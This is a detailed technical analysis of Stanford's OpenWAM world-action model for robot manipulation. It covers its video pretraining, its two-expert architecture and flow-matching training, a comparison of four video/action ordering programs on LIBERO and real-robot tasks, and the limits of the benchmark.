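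The most likely explanation is that OpenWAM's short task training gave the original Wan2.2 too little time to adjust to everything at once, while robot-video pretraining had made most of those adjustments in advance. Training OpenWAM from the original Wan2.2 with Fast-WAM's batch size, learning rate and number of updates would test this, but Yu and colleagues report no such run. If that model scored well above 90%, the 29-point gain would mostly measure how much task training the robot video saves. If it stayed near 70%, image size or the chunk-by-chunk design would look more important.

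A later result is consistent with the idea that longer task training reduces the gain on LIBERO. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports a similar comparison with 30,000 updates of task training. The model that started from the original Wan weights averaged 94.7% on LIBERO. Pretraining on up to 10,000 hours of real-robot recordings raised the average to between 98.1% and 98.95%, a gain of 3.4 to 4.25 points.

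The same pretraining made a far bigger difference on LIBERO-Plus, a harder benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks, for instance by moving the camera. It raised the score from 57.2% to 93.7%. These were single training runs, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. In tests by Yu, Li and colleagues, Fast-WAM showed a similar weakness, scoring 97.0% on LIBERO but 55.3% on a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks.

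Some robot-trained video models bring smaller improvements. In *ViewDreamer* (2026), starting the same policy from a robot world model instead of Wan2.2-5B raised success under camera changes from 46.0% to 53.6%. Still, altered scenes are a better test of the value of robot video than standard LIBERO, where a model without it can already score above 95%. Yu and colleagues didn't test their three starting points on LIBERO-Plus.

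### The released checkpoint

The OpenWAM team has released its code and one set of video weights, a file of about 20 gigabytes on Hugging Face. The project page has no weights for the trained policies or the dynamics models, so anyone checking the LIBERO scores has to repeat the task training.

The OpenWAM model card describes the weights as an intermediate research checkpoint. The card covers a phase of training on eight GPUs, whereas the paper describes a run on 32. Neither makes clear whether the released weights come from an earlier stage of the model used in the experiments or from a separate run. Someone who starts from these weights and scores below 97.8% won't know whether the cause is their own training or the checkpoint.

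Users also need to obtain the autoencoder, text encoder and tokenizer separately, and replace file paths that point to the team's own computers. The release leaves out the optimizer's state, so users can't resume the original training exactly where it stopped. The card's text doesn't specify a licence for the weights, so the terms for reuse are unclear.

The team says in the card that the model's long predictions can stall, drift from what really happens, deform objects or lose detail. On examples from RoboMIND and RoboCOIN, the predicted video doesn't yet reliably follow the recorded manipulation. The team made only limited visual checks, and warns that a lower average pixel error doesn't always mean a better-looking video.

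Of these faults, deformed objects are worse for control than drift. OpenWAM takes new camera images after every chunk, so a prediction that would drift after ten seconds may still be good enough for the next 0.8 seconds. But if the handle of a pan bends in the predicted video, a model that takes its actions from that video may immediately send the gripper to the wrong place.

According to the card, the model trained on 288,000 clips, counting repeats, in the final 1,000 updates of this phase. Of these, 278,314 came from a single camera. The other 9,686, or about 3%, combined several synchronized cameras in one picture, which resembles the two-camera input that OpenWAM uses on LIBERO.

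### Did the video model train on LIBERO?

The OpenWAM model card lists LIBERO among its video sources, but the paper's corpus table doesn't. The card also omits Open X-Embodiment, which supplies 39% of the recordings in the paper's table. The card covers only the data available during one phase, and the team may have changed the mix between phases.

The final model may have continued from the released checkpoint, in which case dropping LIBERO later would not have undone what the model had already learned from it. Or the team may have started again from the original Wan2.2 without any LIBERO video. Yu and colleagues write that pretraining began from Wan2.2, which is consistent with both possibilities.

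If the pretraining data included LIBERO video, some of the 29-point gain between the two starting points would come from extra training on LIBERO. The robot-trained model would have been trained to predict scenes from the benchmark before its task training began, while the original Wan2.2 had to learn them within 10,000 small updates. The card describes side-by-side pairs of LIBERO camera views, close to the arrangement OpenWAM uses when it controls the robot.

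The concern is that the models in the comparison may have had very different amounts of training on the same tasks. This wouldn't amount to training on the test trials, because those are new attempts in the simulator, and every OpenWAM policy trains on the LIBERO demonstrations anyway.

The size of the difference depends on which LIBERO suites the team included and how often their clips appeared, neither of which the team has published. Suppose the team included all 6,500 LIBERO demonstrations once each and drew single-camera clips evenly from its pool of about 1.05 million. LIBERO would then account for roughly 1,700 clips in the final 1,000 updates. If the team instead drew equally from each of the nine single-camera sources on the card, the figure would be about 31,000. Even though it covers only the last part of one phase, 31,000 would be substantial next to the 100,000 examples in all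 of OpenWAM's task training.

If the video model was pretrained on LIBERO data, the comparison among OpenWAM's four versions would be less affected than the transfer experiments, because all four versions start from that same model. For the transfer experiments, Yu and colleagues chose four LIBERO-90 tasks outside the ten in LIBERO-Long, but the video model may already have trained on those scenes if its pretraining included LIBERO-90. A list of the clips used to train the final checkpoint would show whether it did.

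## One network, four ways to order video and action

The pretrained video model can continue a picture of a robot arm but cannot output commands. Yu and colleagues add a second, smaller network for commands and train the two together on task demonstrations. They train four versions, which they call interaction programs, with the same layers, data and training settings. The versions differ in whether the model generates the future video first, the commands first or both at once, and in whether video and commands can affect each other.

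Each program is trained separately, with three copies on each of four LIBERO suites, so the comparison uses 48 trained models.

### Two experts that share attention

The design is a Mixture-of-Transformers, which Liang, Yu and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of the same name for models that handle text, images and speech together. An ordinary transformer applies the same weights to every token. Liang and colleagues examined one trained on all three kinds of data and found that tokens of each kind still occupied a separate region of its internal representation. So they gave each kind its own weights and shared only the attention.

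OpenWAM has two kinds of token, video and action. In each layer, a token x of kind m first produces a query, a key and a value, using matrices that belong to its kind:

q = Q_m x,  k = K_m x,  v = V_m x

The attention step then makes no distinction between kinds. It compares the token's query with the key of every token j that the design lets it attend to, and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches:

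a = Σ_j softmax_j(q · k_j / √128) v_j

Each of 24 attention heads does this separately, on lists of 128 numbers. The result then goes through output, normalization and feed-forward layers, which are again specific to the token's type. A video token covering the pan's handle and an action token for closing the gripper therefore go through different weights, but either can use information from the other.

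In a Mixture-of-Transformers, each token's type determines which weights apply to it. The model therefore doesn't need a learned router to pick some of the weights for each token, unlike mixture-of-experts, a similarly named method commonly used to enlarge language models.

According to the project page, OpenWAM's video expert has five billion parameters and its action expert has two billion. Both have 30 layers. A token is a list of 3,072 numbers in the video expert and 2,048 in the action expert. Queries and keys must have the same length, so the action expert's matrices expand its tokens to 3,072 numbers for the attention step, and another matrix reduces the result to 2,048. LingBot-VA has a similar pair of networks, but its action network is 768 numbers wide and adds about 350 million parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the smaller size because they consider actions inherently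 simpler than video.

The action expert starts as a narrowed copy of the pretrained video layers instead of with random weights. In LingBot-VA's tests, a randomly initialized action network trained slowly and unstably. At first its outputs were distributed very differently from the video network's, which disrupted the attention the two networks shared.

LingBot-VA instead interpolates the video weights down to the smaller width and multiplies them by √(d_v/d_a), where d_v and d_a are the widths of the video and action networks. This factor compensates for the lower variance of a sum over fewer inputs. It is √(3,072/768) = 2 for LingBot-VA and would be about 1.22 for OpenWAM. OpenWAM's input and output layers for commands are initialized separately because the video model has no matching weights to copy.

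### Separate experts against one shared network

To find out whether the second expert was worth adding, Yu and colleagues also trained a version in which the pretrained video network processes both kinds of token with the same weights. Both designs started from the robot-video weights and used the same demonstrations and training procedure. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Long, in per cent:

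| Architecture | VTA | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Separate experts | 97.8 | 96.6 |

Separate experts cut VTA's failures from 7.2 to 2.2 per 100 trials and Joint's from 6.4 to 3.4. If each score comes from at least 500 trials, VTA's gain is well beyond what chance would produce, and Joint's is a little beyond it. The difference between the two gains, five points versus three, could easily be due to chance.

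The shared network still does well, so most of OpenWAM's performance on this suite evidently doesn't depend on separating the experts. Robot-video pretraining made a far bigger difference.

It's less clear why separation helps. The separate design has seven billion parameters and the shared one about five billion, so the extra capacity may account for some of the gain. Interference may also contribute, because in a shared network every update that improves the commands also changes the weights that generate video. A fair test would give the shared network two billion more parameters, or shrink both experts until the totals matched.

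Liang and colleagues tested their Mixture-of-Transformers on other kinds of data against a mixture-of-experts model that had more parameters in total but needed the same computation per token. The Mixture-of-Transformers still did better, especially on images and speech. Among robot models, results from Wang et al.'s OpenWAM also support dedicated capacity for actions. Parameter count is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though neither result settles the question for the Stanford model.

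### One chunk in numbers

A few seconds into the frying-pan task, the autoencoder has turned the front and wrist images into two 8 by 8 grids with 48 numbers per cell. OpenWAM places the grids side by side on a canvas 8 cells high and 16 wide, then cuts it into patches of 2 by 2 cells. That gives 4 × 8 = 32 tokens, each starting out as 192 numbers. Because both views are on one canvas, ordinary attention can relate the handle in the front view to the gripper in the wrist view.

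The four future latent frames in a chunk therefore contain 128 video tokens. Each latent frame lines up with four of the chunk's 16 commands, so the network can match each part of the video to its commands.

The instruction enters both experts through a separate attention step. OpenWAM converts the eight proprioception numbers to the width of each expert and adds them to that expert's tokens once per chunk, rather than giving proprioception its own token.

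The history holds up to 15 earlier chunks of video and the commands from the same period. At the beginning of a trial there is no history, only one image taken after the objects have settled. Yu and colleagues include starts like this in training, so the model doesn't need invented frames to fill the gap. A full-length trial lasts about 50 chunks, so late in a long task the model can no longer attend to the first actions and has to rely on their effects on the scene, such as an open drawer.

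After each chunk, the new camera images are added to the history, replacing any the model predicted for that period. Nothing moves in simulation while the model computes, so a slow program isn't penalized on LIBERO. On a real robot, it would add pauses or leave the robot acting on old images.

### From noise to video and commands

Both experts learn by flow matching, a form of denoising in which the network estimates a direction of travel from noise to data. Let Z* be the clean target, either the video latents or the commands, and let ε be random noise of the same size. For a number τ between 0 and 1, training mixes the two:

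Z_τ = (1 − τ) ε + τ Z*

At τ = 0 this is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the clean target. The velocity along the straight line between them is

u = Z* − ε

and the network v_θ learns to estimate it from the noisy mixture by minimizing the average squared error:

L = E ‖v_θ(Z_τ | c, τ) − u‖²

Here c is everything the network may use, which depends on the program.

Suppose one number in a command should be 0.6, and its random noise is −1.0. At τ = 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.6. The correct velocity is 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. Moving at that rate from τ = 0.25 to τ = 1 adds 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, which brings the number to 0.6.

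One step would be enough if the predicted velocity were exact, but many clean targets could have produced the same noisy mixture, and training with squared error pushes the network towards their average. If the robot could grip the pan from above or from the side, the first estimate points somewhere between the two. A small step in that direction leaves a mixture that fits one grip slightly better than the other, so the next estimate is closer to that grip. OpenWAM takes 20 such steps for video and 20 for commands.

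The steps aren't the same for both. Write σ = 1 − τ for the share of noise. Yu and colleagues pick noise levels evenly and then shift them with

S_s(σ) = sσ / (1 + (s − 1)σ)

using s = 5 for video and s = 1 for actions. At σ = 0.5, the video formula gives 2.5/3 = 0.83, while the action formula leaves 0.5 unchanged. Video therefore trains mostly at high noise. Neighbouring parts of a video are so alike that a network can still make out the scene when half the mixture is noise, and without the shift much of the training would be too easy.

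Generation uses the same shifts. If the 20 steps are evenly spaced before shifting, the noise disappears at very different rates:

| Steps completed | Noise left in actions | Noise left in video |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 94% |
| 10 | 50% | 83% |
| 15 | 25% | 63% |
| 19 | 5% | 21% |

The training loss gives the most weight to examples with medium noise and none to those that are pure noise. Yu and colleagues average the video and action losses separately, then add them with equal weight, because otherwise the 24,576 video numbers in each chunk would outweigh the 112 command numbers.

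When generating video, OpenWAM also uses classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make the output follow its text more closely. In the usual form, the network estimates the velocity once with the text and once without it, and moves along

v_without + 5 × (v_with − v_without)

where 5 is OpenWAM's guidance scale. This roughly doubles the work of each video step. The commands don't use guidance.

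### The four programs

In every program, both experts receive the instruction, the current images, proprioception and the history. The programs differ only in how they connect future video and future actions. Each pass in the table takes 20 denoising steps.

| Program | First pass | Second pass | Future video attends to | Future actions attend to | Needed before the robot can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
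| VTA | Video | Actions | No future actions | Finished video | Both passes |
| ATV | Actions | Video | Finished actions | No future video | First pass |
| Joint | Both | None | Unfinished actions | Unfinished video | Whole pass |
| Decoupled | Both | None | No future actions | No future video | Action part only |

Fast-WAM already had patterns closely resembling VTA, Joint and Decoupled, so action-then-video (ATV) is the main addition. Wang et al.'s OpenWAM offers the same four patterns of attention between video and actions.

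VTA follows the factorization p(O | C) × p(A | O, C). In the frying-pan task, it first generates 0.8 seconds of video of the gripper closing on the handle, with no future commands to attend to. A second pass then starts from fresh noise and generates 16 commands that attend to the whole video. The last frame can therefore influence the first command, which helps if the approach depends on where the gripper has to end up.

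Two passes may take less than twice as long as one. The video doesn't change during the second pass, so the model can process it once, store the keys and values, and reuse them for all 20 action steps. The video pass should take most of the time because it runs the larger expert and uses guidance. Yu and colleagues don't report how long each program takes per chunk.

ATV follows p(A | C) × p(O | A, C). It generates the commands from the context alone, then a video of their expected effect. If the commands close the gripper too early, the video should show it missing the handle. But nothing in these trials uses the video to catch such errors, and the robot could start moving before video generation begins.

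The Joint method models p(O, A | C) directly. At every step, the unfinished video and the unfinished action commands can attend to each other. If the commands begin to move towards a grip from above, the video can shift towards showing that grip, and the commands can then adjust to the video.

In Joint, the video and the commands can influence each other, but the noise schedule clears the commands faster. If both outputs take their steps together, the commands have a quarter of their noise left after 15 steps, while the video has 63%. Most of each command is therefore set before the video is clear. LingBot-VA shows that a model can choose good actions from imperfect video, since it stops denoising its video with 40% of the noise left. Joint's video doesn't reach that level until about step 18, when the commands have around 12% of their noise left. By then, fine detail in the predicted video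 can do little to change them. Testing a version with the same noise schedule for both outputs would show whether this matters.

Decoupled generates video and actions in one pass but blocks attention between future video and future actions in both directions. It models their joint probability as p(O | C) × p(A | C), which is correct only if the video and actions are independent given the context, and they usually aren't. Suppose 60% of people grip the pan from above and 40% from the side, and the context doesn't indicate which grip comes next. A Decoupled model that matched those proportions in both outputs would show one grip in the video and carry out the other 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

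That disagreement may not matter for controlling the robot. A good grip from above still works if the unused video shows one from the side. As the arm moves, the current images and the history also show which grip is under way, so the next video and action predictions should agree more often. Decoupled can still benefit from learning to predict video, because it uses the video expert's representation of the current images and the history to produce commands.

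ATV and Decoupled both generate commands from the context alone, without future video, so any real difference in how well they control a robot must come from training. In ATV, the video expert learns to predict the results of given commands, while in Decoupled it learns to predict the future without them. These tasks may shape the shared representations differently. Comparing VTA with Decoupled instead tests whether generated video gives the action expert useful information while the robot is working.

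### Training on recordings, running on predictions

VTA's action stage trains with recorded video but runs on generated video, because the next 0.8 seconds haven't been recorded yet. ATV has the same mismatch in its video stage, which trains with recorded commands but runs on generated ones. Training a later stage with recorded inputs instead of the earlier stage's output is called teacher forcing.

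Generating a video for every training example would make training far slower, because each video takes 20 steps. The generated video might also not match the recorded commands. If it showed a grip from the side when the demonstrator had gripped from above, the action stage would be trained to produce commands that don't fit the video.

But this training gives the action stage no practice with bad video. According to the OpenWAM model card, long predictions from the released video model can blur details and deform objects, and smaller faults of this kind could appear within a chunk. If the video puts the handle a centimetre too far left, a well-trained action stage will send the gripper a centimetre too far left. If the handle bends as the gripper approaches, there may be no correct commands, and the recordings don't show what to do.

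The action stage works directly on the latents, so it could be affected by differences between generated and recorded latents that a person wouldn't notice in the decoded pictures.

Replanning limits the damage because the next video starts from the gripper's actual position. This works well if the gripper has merely missed, but less well if the miss has knocked the pan into a position that no demonstration covers, because the next predicted video is then more likely to be wrong too.

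The problem doesn't affect ATV's commands, because they never depend on generated video. Joint has a milder version of it. In training, the video and commands each attend to a noisy copy of the correct version of the other. During generation, each attends to the model's unfinished version of the other, so an early mistake in one can spread to both.

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that teacher forcing suits robots particularly well, because a robot keeps receiving real observations. This holds for the history, which is real in both training and use, but not for the future video in the current chunk, which the model has to predict.

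Training on noisy video, which lets LingBot-VA stop denoising early, is also a partial remedy. The team adds the noise half the time, and it should make the action network less sensitive to small flaws. Yuan and colleagues borrowed the technique for Fast-WAM-IDM, the version of Fast-WAM most like VTA, but Yu and colleagues describe no such step for OpenWAM. Random noise also imitates some errors poorly, because it disturbs every part of the picture independently, whereas generated video can show a bent handle without any visible noise.

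VTA fails in only 2.2% of trials on LIBERO-Long, so fully fixing the mismatch could raise its success rate there by at most 2.2 percentage points. The mismatch could do more harm on tasks where the video predictor makes more mistakes.

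## How the four ways performed, October 2026

### Scores on the four suites

The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, that Yu and colleagues found for three copies of each program, trained with different random seeds. Each copy ran 500 episodes per suite, and the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations across the copies. The last column converts the averages into failures.

| Program | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Mean | Failures per 2,000 episodes |
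|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTA | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 98.4 ± 0.5 | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 98.6 | 29 |
| Decoupled | 97.8 ± 0.5 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 98.0 ± 0.2 | 97.0 ± 0.4 | 98.0 | 41 |
| Joint | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 98.2 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 96.6 ± 0.5 | 97.6 | 49 |
| ATV | 96.6 ± 0.6 | 98.0 ± 0.4 | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.3 | 96.8 | 64 |

Every score is above 95%, and the programs rank in the same order on all four suites. If the programs were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 14,000 tries, so at least some of the differences are real.

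The differences between the four ways are small. On LIBERO-Long, VTA failed in about 11 of 500 episodes, Decoupled in 15, Joint in 17 and ATV in 23. The standard deviation between copies of the same program is about two episodes. VTA's lead of 12 episodes over ATV is far larger than that, but the gap between Decoupled and Joint is about the same size.

The spread between copies probably understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for which layouts the simulator happened to draw. If each episode independently had a 97% chance of success, a 500-episode score would have a standard deviation of about four episodes. The copies may vary less than that because they all fail on the same difficult layouts. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, redrew LIBERO's starting layouts for three other policies and ran each policy 10,000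 times. Success rates changed by less than a percentage point. This is reassuring about the general level of LIBERO scores, but Decoupled and Joint also differ by less than a point on every suite.

Because the programs were tested on the same layouts, Yu and colleagues could compare them layout by layout, which is a more sensitive test. On LIBERO-Long, a typical copy of VTA fails on 11 layouts and a typical copy of ATV fails on 23. Even if these two copies never failed on the same layout, ATV would have at least 23 of the 34 failures only about 3% of the time if the two were equally likely to fail. The strongest evidence for a real difference between VTA and Decoupled would be if Decoupled failed on all 11 of VTA's layouts and on four more. If the two were equally likely to fail, all four extra failures would still be Decoupled's one time in 16, so a single copy of each isn't enough to show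 whether they differ.

More runs can detect small differences between policies. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each policy three times from the same 2,000 LIBERO starts and found a difference of 0.47 points between two policies, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.82. That interval doesn't include random variation between training runs, which OpenWAM's three copies would capture. Yu and colleagues have published only averages, so nobody else can run the paired test.

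### Commands that ignore the predicted video

Joint scores slightly below Decoupled on LIBERO, whereas it should be clearly ahead if its exchange between video and commands were important there. Yu and colleagues conclude on their project page that strong control on LIBERO-Long doesn't require attention between future video and future actions, and their results support this. Decoupled leads on all four suites, but if the two were equally good, one or the other would still lead on all four an eighth of the time, so the results don't show that Decoupled is better.

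Decoupled starts from the robot-video weights that raised VTA's and Joint's scores by about 30 points, and it keeps learning to predict video during task training, so this isn't evidence against learning from video. Yu and colleagues would need to train a fifth version without the video loss to measure what video prediction adds at that stage. The nearest evidence is from Fast-WAM, whose LIBERO score fell by about four points when its team removed that loss.

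Generated video may also help a little. VTA failed 29 times in 2,000 episodes and Decoupled 41, so letting the commands depend on a finished video may prevent more than a quarter of the failures. Fast-WAM shows a similar small advantage for generating video first, mostly on LIBERO-Long. In Fast-WAM's tests, however, Joint, which generates video and commands together, scored slightly higher on average than generating video first, the reverse of OpenWAM's result. Which of those two does better may depend on details such as OpenWAM's separate noise schedules for video and commands.

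ATV's low score is harder to explain. It failed 64 times in 2,000 episodes, compared with 41 for Decoupled. Neither uses future video to choose its commands, so the cause must lie in training. ATV's video expert trains with the recorded commands, so it relies less on the images and the instruction to infer what the robot is about to do. Decoupled's video expert has to infer this without the commands, and what it learns may be useful to the action expert. If this is right, the best way to train a video predictor for control is to withhold the actions, even if the robot never uses the video. Yu and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. They could hide the commands from ATV's video expert in half of the training examples and see whether its score rises.

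### Against other systems

VTA has the highest average in Yu and colleagues' results table. It beats LingBot-VA, which averages 98.5%, by a tenth of a point before rounding, or two episodes in 2,000. LingBot-VA scores higher on LIBERO-Long, with 98.5% to VTA's 97.8%.

The baseline scores come from each system's own paper, so the training and testing differ as well as the models. Yu and colleagues trained separate OpenWAM models for each suite, while the Fast-WAM team trained one model on all four. OpenWAM's episodes can also run longer than in the original protocol, which gives a robot more time to recover from a mistake. Teams may also differ in how they choose checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so a team can test several checkpoints and report the best score. When Jiang and colleagues did this deliberately with a small model,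 its LIBERO-Long score rose from 88.0% to 92.4%, a gain larger than the gap between any two of OpenWAM's programs.

This comparison is too loose to support conclusions about small differences, but it can support conclusions about large ones. OpenVLA, an early VLA, scored 53.7% on LIBERO-Long, and differences in protocol are unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. The comparison also shows that all four OpenWAM programs perform about as well as the strongest published systems, though it can't establish that VTA is better than LingBot-VA.

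Close comparisons like this are common in the field. Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026. They also checked papers that claimed to beat the previous best score, and found that the published numbers could establish a statistically significant gain in only 19.8% of LIBERO comparisons. Many of the other gains may be real, but the averages alone aren't enough to show it.

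### A benchmark near its ceiling

The small model in Jiang and colleagues' checkpoint test had about 90 million parameters, compared with OpenWAM's seven billion. It consists of an image encoder and a simple network that outputs commands. It doesn't predict video and has no robot pretraining. It can't process written instructions, so it receives a learned code that identifies each task. Its best checkpoints scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long, for an average of 97.6%, the same as Joint's.

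This makes Decoupled's success much less surprising. If a model can look up the task and choose the right movement directly from the current image, the future video adds little. A high score on three of the four suites is therefore not evidence that a robot needs to predict anything.

LIBERO-Long is a partial exception, because the small model scored at least three points below every OpenWAM program there. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) also found that this suite separated models best. The six models it tested averaged between 96.52% and 98.10% on LIBERO overall, and five of them scored lowest on LIBERO-Long. But the best systems score about 98%, which leaves only about ten failures in 500 by which to compare them.

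The deeper problem is that the test episodes closely resemble the demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that both use the same instructions, objects, scenes and goals, and that only the objects' starting positions differ slightly. They tested three VLAs under larger changes. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model still reached for where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still carried out the original task. The success rates of two of the three, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero when the target object was moved more than a small distance.

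Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks and tested ten VLAs. These are the success rates, in per cent, of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA and one of the stronger models:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97.1 |
| Different background | 92.4 |
| Different lighting | 85.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1 |
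| Noisy or blurred images | 76.7 |
| Moved camera | 59.7 |
| Different starting pose of the arm | 37.2 |

A wrist camera helped a great deal. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT scored only 16.8% when the main camera was moved. The good result for reworded instructions is less impressive than it looks, because the model often ignored the instruction. Deleting the instruction barely changed the score on LIBERO-Object but lowered it much more on LIBERO-Long.

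World-action models can be just as fragile. This table compares LIBERO averages with LIBERO-Plus scores for six systems trained without LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. ABot-M0's figures come from *RoboSeed* (2026), which ran all 10,030 variants, and ΔWAM's come from *ΔWAM* (2026). The other LIBERO-Plus scores appear in Huawei's *Faster-WAM* paper.

| System | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 51.5 |
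| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 69.5 |
| Huawei's Faster-WAM | 98.3 | 78.3 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 87.8 |

The systems' scores are within two points of each other on LIBERO but up to 36 points apart on LIBERO-Plus. Different teams ran these tests, and published figures for Fast-WAM alone vary by several points, so small gaps in the last column mean little. That variation is far too small to explain the 36-point range.

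Changes to the robot's own equipment have a similar effect. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the hardware setup in 11 ways, and average success fell from 93.2% to 77.0%, 59.4% and 50.8% at three increasing levels of severity.

### Would harder scenes separate the programs?

One can reasonably argue that generating video should help in unfamiliar situations, which LIBERO barely tests. The same argument applies to Fast-WAM's results. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) notes that the evidence for skipping the video comes from tests that resemble the training data, and describes the question as still contested.

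Zhao and colleagues argue that a policy without access to a predicted future may lack information about motion that it needs in unseen environments. Their system, also called *Faster-WAM* but unrelated to Huawei's, therefore keeps the prediction while the robot is acting. It saves time by running the video expert once instead of fully denoising the video.

Huawei's system is strong evidence that a robot can be robust without generating future video. Its action network uses only the current image, yet it scored 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, nearly nine points above LingBot-VA, which generates video and also had robot pretraining. Fast-WAM starts from the same Wan2.2 weights as Huawei's system but scored only 51.5%. The gap between those two is widest when the camera moves, with Huawei's system at 76.5% and Fast-WAM at 16.4%. The Huawei team shrank the action network to a single layer and stopped giving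 it the instruction and proprioception directly, so that everything reached it through the video model. Both changes improved performance in altered scenes, so Fast-WAM's weakness there can't be attributed to the lack of video generation alone. A version of Huawei's model that did generate video might do better, but the team hasn't reported one.

The cleanest comparison comes from *Flex-π* (2026), which describes one trained model that can generate video and actions together or actions alone. On LIBERO-Plus, generating both worked better when the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the layout or the image noise changed. Generating actions alone worked better when the camera, lighting or background changed. A plausible reason is that the model predicts video poorly when a scene looks unfamiliar, and the bad video then makes the actions worse. A new starting pose leaves the scene looking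 normal, so the video would stay useful. Image noise doesn't fit this explanation, since it also changes how everything looks.

Harder scenes can also change the ranking of designs. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of adding prediction to the same VLA. The models predict features of future images instead of full video. One design, WM-Align, uses prediction only as a training signal, as Fast-WAM does. Another, WM-MoT, has a separate expert that predicts the future, which the action expert can attend to while the robot is working.

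| Design | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 96.7 | 71.8 |
| WM-Align | 98.6 | 74.1 |
| WM-Ext (separate predictor) | 98.2 | 74.7 |
| WM-MoT | 97.9 | 76.2 |
| WM-Query (extra prediction tokens) | 97.6 | 72.9 |

WM-Align fell from first of the four on LIBERO to third on LIBERO-Plus, while WM-MoT rose from third to first. This suggests that giving the action expert access to a predicted future helps, but WM-MoT led WM-Align by only 2.1 points on LIBERO-Plus and also has an extra network.

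These results make it likely that the scores of OpenWAM's four programs would spread out on LIBERO-Plus, but they don't reliably predict the order. VTA might gain when the arm starts somewhere new and lose when the camera moves. The test would take fairly little compute, because the models trained on LIBERO need no further training and it wouldn't require many episodes. When Yu, Li and colleagues ran two related models once each on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, the first model completed 71 moved-camera tasks that the second failed, and the second completed nine that the first failed. Yu and colleagues have published no such test of the four programs.

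### Trials on a two-armed robot

Yu and colleagues tested VTA and Joint on a real robot with two Franka Research 3 arms, parallel-jaw grippers, a camera on each wrist and a third camera in the centre. Each action has 20 numbers, ten per arm: three for position, six for orientation and one for gripper width. The model gives each arm's target poses relative to where that arm was at the start of the chunk, so the same short movement has the same numbers wherever it begins.

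The robot had three tasks:

- **Toast:** put a slice of bread in a toaster and switch it on. The bread bends, and the slot leaves little room for error.
- **Cube:** finish the last layer of a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube by pushing and turning it.
- **Cups:** sort cups by colour, in an order that can vary.

People controlled the arms to record 200 demonstrations each for the toast and cube tasks and 180 for the cups task. At 30 seconds each, the 580 demonstrations total just under five hours. The table gives successes out of the number of trials.

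| Program | Toast | Cube | Cups | Average of the three rates | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTA | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 34 of 36 | 92.1% | 125 of 136 |
| Joint | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 33 of 36 | 91.9% | 125 of 136 |

The two programs had the same number of successes. Their averages differ by 0.2 points only because each task counts equally and the cups task had fewer trials.

Scores from 50 trials are imprecise. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Jiang and colleagues also use. For a success rate p in n trials, its ends are

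[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. VTA's 46 successes in 50 give p = 0.92, and the formula gives 0.89 ± 0.08. The true success rate on toast could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. The two-trial gap between the programs on the cube is well within that range.

Combining the tasks helps, but not enough to show that the programs are equally good. Each succeeded in 125 of 136 trials, so either one's true success rate could be about seven points higher than the other's. On LIBERO, VTA leads Joint by one point. Yu and colleagues would need roughly 11,000 robot trials of each program to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small.

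The trials show that both programs can learn fairly delicate two-handed work from about five hours of demonstrations. It's harder to judge how good 92% is, because Yu and colleagues ran no outside system on the same tasks. They didn't run ATV or Decoupled either. Omitting Decoupled matters more, because a robot using it could skip video generation and respond faster. If it also succeeded in about 92% of trials, there would be little reason to generate video for these tasks.

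LIBERO scores are a poor substitute for those missing trials. The Huawei team compared four systems on a real one-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks and usually 20 trials per task. LingBot-VA has the highest LIBERO average of the four, but it had the lowest success rate, 52.5%, and took almost 11 seconds to compute each chunk. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 86.3%, despite having the lowest LIBERO average.

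## A second project called OpenWAM

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) published *OpenWAM: An Open, Modular Exploration Towards Systematic World-Action Model Pretraining* on 7 September 2026, a month before the Stanford paper. Like the Stanford team, they were trying to find out which design choices matter in a world-action model. The 24 authors work at universities in Singapore, mainland China and Hong Kong, and none is on the Stanford team. One of the two senior authors, Hang Zhao, also co-wrote Fast-WAM.

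The download pages are easy to mix up because the OpenWAM account on GitHub belongs to Stanford, while the one on Hugging Face belongs to Wang et al.

| | Stanford's OpenWAM | Wang et al.'s OpenWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authors | Heng Yu, David Yuan, Juze Zhang | Yuran Wang, Siqiao Huang |
| Paper | 6 October 2026 | 7 September 2026 |
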